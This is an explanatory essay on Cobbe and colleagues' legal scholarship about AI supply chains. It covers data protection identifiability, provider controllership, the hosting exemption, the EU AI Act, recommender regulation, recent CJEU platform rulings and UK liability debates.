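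Singh and colleagues acknowledge that each company would probably store its own records, so somebody would have to join them together. The records may be sensitive, and they quickly become too complicated for most people to read. The researchers also recognise that a company has mixed motives for keeping records, since they could be used to clear it of blame or to prove its responsibility. They suggest that technical standards, secure logs and independent verification could help.

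Bargaining power is a harder problem. The 2018 paper suggests that an organisation could use its contracts to demand records from the companies it deals with. Amazon could realistically do this, but a small proctoring company that has to accept Amazon's standard terms can't demand much. The unequal dependence that Cobbe and her co-authors described five years later is a good reason to doubt that contracts would ever produce a complete record. A law could require one, though it would have to apply in every country in the chain.

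Even a complete provenance record, which would list everything that went into a model, wouldn't show how much each part contributed to the student's failed match. Hopkins and colleagues compare a model trained by several organisations to a blended soup, because nobody can easily separate the ingredients afterwards.

In *What lies beneath*, Cobbe, Norval and Singh (2020) turned from data to the companies whose infrastructure supports websites and apps. Most public debate about concentration on the internet had concerned firms with huge audiences, such as Facebook and Netflix. They found a similar trend towards a few dominant firms in the supply chains behind online services, but outsiders could hardly see it and lacked legal or technical means to uncover which companies a service relied on. They recommend more transparency first, so that policymakers can decide whether concentration calls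 for intervention.

Researchers can see part of this infrastructure from outside. *Measuring the Consolidation of DNS and Web Hosting Providers* (2021) reports that five companies (Cloudflare, Amazon, Akamai, Fastly and Google) host about 60% of the front pages of the 10,000 most popular websites. This supports the claim about concentration, although three of the five are not among the AI providers that Cobbe worries about most. The method can identify the company that delivers a web page, but an outside observer cannot see a proctoring company's server send a photograph to Amazon for checking. The 2020 paper's call for more transparency still looks sound for these deeper links.

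### Identifiability and data protection law

Data protection law is one of the few bodies of law that already apply to data as it passes from company to company. It covers only personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable can depend on who holds the data. If a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes and keeps the key, it can still identify them, but a researcher who receives only the coded records may not be able to.

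The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It gave each comment a code and sent 1,104 comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, which never received the names or the key matching codes to names. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

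According to Burton in *Rethinking Personal Data*, the court decided that the comments were personal data for the SRB, because it held the key. They might not have been personal data for Deloitte if it had no reasonable means of finding out who wrote them. But the court decided that the SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte when it collected the comments, whether or not they would be personal data for Deloitte.

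In *A relative mess* (2026), Cobbe objects that the court's way of deciding who is identifiable systematically puts some members of a supply chain outside data protection law and gives them effective immunity for "shadow processing". By this Cobbe means that companies speculatively accumulate data about people and extract value from it where the law does not reach.

Exam monitoring shows how this could happen. Suppose the proctoring company sends records of students' typing and eye movements to an analytics firm, labelled with codes that the firm can't link to names. The firm uses the records to build a product that detects "suspicious" behaviour and sells it to other universities. If a student asks the firm to delete her records, it can reply that it holds no personal data. The proctoring company still has duties towards her, but it may have no say in what the analytics firm does next beyond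 what their contract provides. Cobbe considers private law, such as contract, unsuitable for controlling this, and also objects that the court's test operates retrospectively and leaves many parties unsure of their position. The article proposes a "contextual and pluralistic" test that would take better account of how many parties now handle the same data.

There is a reasonable case for the court's approach. A firm that can't tell which records belong to a student can't easily show them to her or delete them, and forcing it to try might require it to collect her name. Burton, a lawyer at a firm with a large data protection practice, welcomes the flexibility and points out that the ruling rewards companies for removing identities before they share data. The approach also has a limit, since the data count as personal again as soon as they reach someone who can identify the people concerned.

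But Burton's list of practical difficulties supports Cobbe's case. Two companies may now disagree in good faith about whether the law covers a file they share, and their lawyers will have to negotiate over it. The court also did not say whether the result would have been the same if Deloitte had been a processor acting on the SRB's instructions, which is a large gap because many AI providers claim that role.

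The court's test does little harm if the recipient performs one calculation with the data and deletes the file. Cobbe's objection is far stronger when the recipient keeps the data to build its own products, because those products can affect the students, or people like them, without anyone learning their names. *The 'Privacy' in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026) raises a similar concern about group harms. It warns that proposals in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, could narrow the meaning of personal data by focusing on whether someone is technically identifiable.

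### Liability rules and downloadable models

A court doesn't always need to trace the whole supply chain. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, praised the 2023 paper but observed that the law has dealt with complex groups of wrongdoers before. Under joint and several liability, for example, an injured person can recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, which can then pursue the others for their shares. The student could sue the proctoring company, which could then pursue Amazon for its share. Much of the work of tracing the chain would then fall to companies that know more about it than she does.

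Cobbe and colleagues say it is crucial to assign accountability to the right actors. This may be less crucial for compensation than they suggest if those actors are jointly liable. But joint liability still requires a harm that the law recognises, and a missed exam may not qualify.

The review also warns that rules aimed at the biggest providers could end up protecting them. If Amazon and a start-up have to run the same expensive compliance programme, Amazon can afford it more easily. The 2023 paper recommends paying particular attention to the biggest providers but doesn't deal with this risk.

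The 2023 paper concentrates on services that providers host themselves, and much of its account of power depends on that arrangement. A provider can change a hosted model overnight, cut off a customer or raise the price. Some developers instead release a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. The developer can't change the copies people have already downloaded, cut off access to them or charge more for them.

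A proctoring company that used a downloaded face recognition model could therefore test one fixed version and keep using it. It could keep its own logs and give an auditor access to the model itself. It would depend much less on the developer, though it might still rent its computers from Amazon. It could also no longer excuse itself by saying that someone else controls the model.

The developer, however, would see even less than Amazon does now. It might not know who had downloaded the model, and it couldn't check customers' identities, watch for misuse or require a student's consent before the model was used. If it later discovered that the model often failed to recognise darker-skinned faces, it could publish a corrected version but couldn't make anyone install it. Errors would still pass downstream, and users there would still be uncertain about the training data unless the developer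 had published it too.

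## Legal responsibility of AI service providers and online platforms

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Service*, Cobbe and Singh (2021) examine what responsibilities a company has under EU law because it controls a model it hosts. They ask whether companies that sell AI as a service (AIaaS) are data controllers or only processors for their customers, and whether the hosting exemption protects them when a customer uses the service illegally.

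### Providers as data controllers

Suppose a dental practice sends recordings of its phone calls to a cloud company, which returns transcripts. A patient calls about a toothache and mentions that he takes medication for depression. The practice wants the transcript for his notes, so it looks like the data controller and the cloud company looks like its processor. The contract probably describes the company as a processor too.

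Cobbe and Singh argue that providers are often joint controllers with their customers for parts of such a process. Their argument is strongest when the provider reuses data. Amazon's terms, for example, have allowed it to use recordings sent to its transcription service to improve its technology unless the customer opts out. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a processor that decides why and how to use personal data becomes a controller for that use. A cloud company that trains a model on Daniel's call needs its own legal basis to do so, and must meet stricter conditions because the call reveals health data. The practice that handed over the recording may share responsibility for doing so, much as Fashion ID did in the "Like" button case.

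The transcription itself is a harder case. The practice decided to get transcripts, but the cloud company chose the training data and built the model, which may transcribe Daniel's accent poorly. Cobbe and colleagues observe that providers largely determine what their customers' applications can do, while the customers may have no AI expertise or access to the model. But bargaining power alone doesn't make a provider a controller. A payroll firm also writes its own software and offers standard terms, and it is still a processor. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, lets processors choose technical details if the controller makes the "essential" decisions, such as which data to use and how long to keep them.

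Whether a provider is a controller therefore depends largely on what it does with the data. In March 2023, OpenAI stopped training by default on data from its developer service, which removed the clearest reason for calling it a controller of that data.

Joint controllership is also hard to put into practice. Cobbe and colleagues doubt that companies can divide a controller's duties when they have no direct relationship or don't know of one another. A dental practice knows its cloud provider, but it can hardly negotiate with Amazon about who will answer Daniel's questions. If the provider insists that it is only a processor, somebody has to sue it or persuade a regulator to investigate.

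The ICO, the UK regulator, took a similar approach in its 2024 consultation on generative AI. It said that an organisation's role should depend on its actual control and influence over each use of data, and that some developers who call themselves processors might be joint controllers. It thought this especially likely for "closed" models, which businesses can use only through the developer's own service, because the developer and the business may share objectives and both influence the processing. This was the regulator's analysis, not a decision against a particular company.

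### Customers' illegal uses

A stalker could build an app that photographs women in the street and sends the pictures to a face recognition service to identify them. The service's provider might claim the hosting exemption, arguing that it only handled material for a customer and didn't know about the stalking.

Cobbe and Singh conclude that AI-as-a-service providers don't qualify for the hosting exemption from liability, which covers storing information at a user's request. A face recognition service analyses a photograph and returns a name the user didn't have, so any storage is incidental. Generative models fit the exemption even less well, because they produce new text or images.

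A provider without the exemption isn't automatically liable. One of the women would still have to show that it broke some other rule, for example by processing images of her face without a legal basis or by carelessly ignoring obvious signs of abuse. A provider that handles millions of requests a day and had no reason to suspect this customer might have a good defence. But it would have to explain its conduct to the court instead of ending the case by pointing to the exemption.

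The 2021 paper raises issues for future regulation but does not set out a draft law. One suggestion, which Cobbe and colleagues repeated in 2023, is to check customers' identities and ask what they intend to do. Such a check might deter a careless stalker, but a more careful one would give a false purpose, such as building a photo album.

### Monitoring customers for misuse

Javadi, Cloete, Cobbe and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable "Artificial Intelligence as a Service"*, propose that providers also monitor customers' use of a service for patterns that suggest misuse. For example, an office door-entry system would send the same few hundred faces every day, while an app for identifying strangers might send thousands of faces, most of them only once. The second pattern wouldn't prove misuse, since a busy hotel could produce something similar, but it would give the provider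 a reason to ask questions.

Monitoring is meant to make providers more accountable, but it also gives them more data and intrudes on people's privacy. To count the different faces a customer sends, a provider must compare them, which means analysing biometric data about people who have never dealt with the provider. A provider that searched transcripts for signs of fraud would read Daniel's call too. It may also need to keep data for longer, because some patterns appear only over days or weeks. OpenAI, for instance, has by default kept material from its developer service for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Because the provider decides to monitor for its own reasons, it is probably a controller for the monitoring.

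A provider could reduce the cost of monitoring by checking the number and timing of requests, and examining their content only when those look suspicious. But it would miss more misuse, because the stalker's app might send just ten photographs a day. A provider that studies its customers' traffic could also learn which of their products are worth copying, so a rule that required monitoring would need to forbid that use of the results. Cobbe and colleagues later added that monitoring shows a provider only the next step or two of the supply chain.

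### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties for high-risk systems on the "provider", the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Cobbe and colleagues criticised a draft of the Act for making customers legally responsible for a system if they used it for a purpose that its provider had not intended.

Suppose a three-person recruitment firm connects a general-purpose language model to its website to rank job applicants. Under the draft Act, the firm could have had to show that the model met training and testing requirements, even though it had never seen the training data. The company that trained the model would have had no obligations. Cobbe and colleagues feared that such firms would pretend to comply, which would be easy because the Act relied heavily on self-regulation and regulators would have limited capacity to check.

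The final Act, in force since August 2024 with different parts applying from different dates, keeps the basic rule. Under Article 25, a company that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, such as recruitment, takes on the provider's duties. But the original provider must now give the new one the information, technical access and other help it needs. Companies that supply components for high-risk systems must generally agree in writing what information and access they will give. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have also had their own duties, which for most include giving documentation to companies that build on their models. The complaint that upstream companies would have no obligations is therefore out of date.

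The complaint about customers is still partly right. Under Article 25, the original provider has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This is defensible, since a company that forbids a use shouldn't have to assist with it. But a provider can then avoid the duty by adding a sentence to its standard terms, while still earning money from recruitment firms that don't read them. Documentation also doesn't give a three-person firm the expertise to assess a large model.

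### Recommendations and private censorship

Social media companies also exercise control through software, and Cobbe has written about how they do so by promoting and removing posts.

In *Regulating Recommending*, Cobbe and Singh (2019) propose regulating the use of recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what to show each user, rather than the content itself. Suppose somebody uploads a video that tells parents to treat measles with bleach. A platform that stores it for anyone with the link does much less to spread it than one that shows it to two million people who never searched for it. If the law restricts only the promotion, the uploader can still post the video.

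They set out six principles, aimed mainly at platforms that recommend whatever their users upload:

- Platforms must recommend lawfully, and those that fail to do so could be banned from recommending.
- Platforms should have only conditional protection from liability for recommending illegal material, and should lose it during a ban.
- Platforms should have a responsibility not to recommend certain problematic material.
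- Platforms should keep records and give users and overseers information about recommendations.
- Recommendations should be off until a user turns them on, and users should have some control over them and an easy way to leave.
- Specific rules should limit the use of recommendations to influence markets, for example when a company favours its own products.

The third principle is the most contentious, because somebody has to decide which legal material is too harmful to promote. Separating recommending from hosting is also not simple, because a platform has to put posts in some order, and even listing the newest first favours people who post often.

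In *Algorithmic Censorship by Social Platforms* (2021), Cobbe examines platforms' use of software to block or remove content. Human moderators see only a small share of posts and often rely on users to report them. Software can check everything, potentially including private messages, before anyone else sees it. Cobbe argues that this could give platforms unprecedented control over communication, with weak accountability and little legitimacy. For example, if a woman privately tells a friend about a sexual assault, no human moderator is likely to see the message, but a filter might block it because of the words she used. Commercial concerns, such as what advertisers will tolerate, could then shape conversations that have nothing to do with advertising. Cobbe thinks people can resist this control, but a few platforms are so dominant that many people would find it hard to leave.

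The usual reply is that large platforms can't moderate without automation. By 2019, users were uploading more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Watching it all once would take about 126,000 people working 40 hours a week. Cobbe accepts that moderation is important and difficult at this scale. In *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020), Tarleton Gillespie answers that even if platforms could automate moderation effectively, it isn't clear that they should.

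The reply shows that a platform of YouTube's size needs software to find most illegal material. Cobbe's concern about power still applies if the company chooses the rules alone, scans private messages or lets software make the final decision, because the reply doesn't justify those practices.

The two papers are in some tension, however. A platform that can be liable for what it recommends has a reason to screen more posts, and software is the cheapest way to do that. Cobbe and Singh's approach reduces the tension only if a platform can stop promoting a doubtful post without deleting it.

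### The EU court's rulings on platforms

The EU's Court of Justice has recently made platforms more responsible through both data protection law and the hosting exemption.

The data protection case, *Russmedia*, began with an anonymous advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia, the marketplace's operator, removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

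In December 2025 the court held that the operator of such a marketplace can be a joint controller with the person who posts the advertisement. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), this applies where a marketplace processes the personal data in users' material for its own commercial purposes. Russmedia's terms gave it broad rights to copy, distribute and modify what users posted. Before publishing an advertisement with sensitive data, an operator must check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, according to PwC's *ECJ*, the operator must refuse to publish without the described person's explicit consent, unless another exception applies. The hosting exemption doesn't remove these duties.

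*Russmedia* supports Cobbe and Singh's view that a company can't avoid being a controller by pointing to the customer who supplied the data. An AI provider that reserves the right to reuse its customers' recordings looks somewhat like Russmedia, but one that only returns a transcript doesn't, and it doesn't publish anything either. Woods (2025) notes that some commentators question how far the ruling applies to other situations.

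The ruling also illustrates the danger described in *Algorithmic Censorship*. A large marketplace can't manually check every advertisement for sensitive data, so it will probably use software. The marketplace has good reason to reject doubtful cases, including a genuine support-group advertisement that mentions the organiser's illness.

The first of the court's two 2026 rulings on hosting concerned Coyote, a French driving app whose users warn one another about roadside police checks. France wanted to stop the app from passing on some of these warnings. According to the CJEU's *Information society services* (2026), the court held on 16 June that a service controls its users' information, and so loses the exemption, if its algorithm determines "under what conditions, how and in which order of priority" to show it. The French court must still decide how this applies to Coyote.

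On 16 July the court applied the same reasoning to YouTube. Italy's communications regulator had fined Google €750,000 over videos promoting gambling and ordered it to remove 630 of them. Before agreeing to share advertising revenue with the videos' creator, Google had reviewed the channel's theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and their titles and descriptions. The judgment, reproduced in kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026), treats knowledge and control as separate grounds for losing the exemption. The review gave Google knowledge of the channel's essential content, even if software did it. Google therefore could not claim to be neutral, although it hadn't watched every video.

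Lawyers disagree about how many platforms these rulings affect. Church (2026), in *EU*, warns that a platform may now lose its exemption if it uses any automatic recommender or moderation system, and that platforms might respond with aggressive automated moderation. Matheson, in *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, reads the rulings more narrowly and says a platform can still sort material and make basic recommendations based on users' preferences. It would lose the exemption only if its algorithm also set priorities in the platform's own interest.

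Church's warning about moderation, written the day after the June ruling, now looks too broad, because in July the court repeated that using software to detect illegal videos does not by itself make a platform lose the exemption. That is also mildly reassuring about proposals to monitor misuse, since a company doesn't automatically lose protection by looking for illegal activity. But even Matheson's reading could cover many social media feeds, because a company that ranks posts to keep people scrolling and sell more advertising is arguably serving its own interest.

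The court and *Regulating Recommending* both treat promotion as an act of the platform, not just of its users. Cobbe and Singh would keep conditional protection for platforms that recommend lawfully, and add duties about records and user choice. But under the court's approach, a platform whose algorithm goes beyond what the exemption allows can't use it, however good its records are. As with AI services, the platform may still have a defence under ordinary liability rules. Both 2026 rulings interpret the E-Commerce Directive, but the Digital Services Act uses very similar language, so the court will probably read it the same way.

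None of the three cases concerned an AI service, but they make the 2021 conclusion about hosting easier to defend. If a driving app can lose the exemption by deciding which warnings to pass on, a company whose model writes the answers will struggle to argue that it only stores content neutrally.

### Passing liability to customers in the UK

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, and the recent EU rulings do not bind its courts, so contracts between AI companies and their customers matter a great deal. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) that powerful technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to "deployers", the organisations that use their systems. The committee said that deployers often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm.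 It wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

This is close to the 2023 criticism of supply chains, although a deployer is sometimes better placed than the developer to prevent harm. The recruitment firm can't retrain the language model, but it alone decides whether a person reads the applications that the model ranks lowest. The committee allows for this by recommending an AI bill that would give every company in the supply chain due diligence duties, graded by its role and the seriousness of the risk.

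The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that issues statements on how English law applies to technology, is much less worried. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce concluded in 2026 that English law can already resolve most disputes about AI liability, and that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms downstream. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports that the taskforce expects contracts to remain the main way to allocate risk within supply chains.

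The taskforce describes who would pay under existing private law, while the committee asks whether that result protects people. A contract can settle which company bears a loss, but a rejected job applicant never signed it and may not know that a model ranked her. If she sues for negligence, she will need to show that the harm was foreseeable. In a supply chain where the developer can't see how its customers use the model, that ignorance may help its defence. But courts ask what a reasonable company would have foreseen, and sorting job applications is a foreseeable use of a language model.

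The government had two months to respond to the committee. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments. On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also listed liability and redress among the gaps in UK regulation.

Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the Joint Committee suggests the EU's AI Act as a possible starting point for the due diligence duties in any bill ministers draft. Ministers would then have to decide whether to copy the exception in Article 25, under which a developer could still use its standard terms to leave a small customer without the help it needs to comply.
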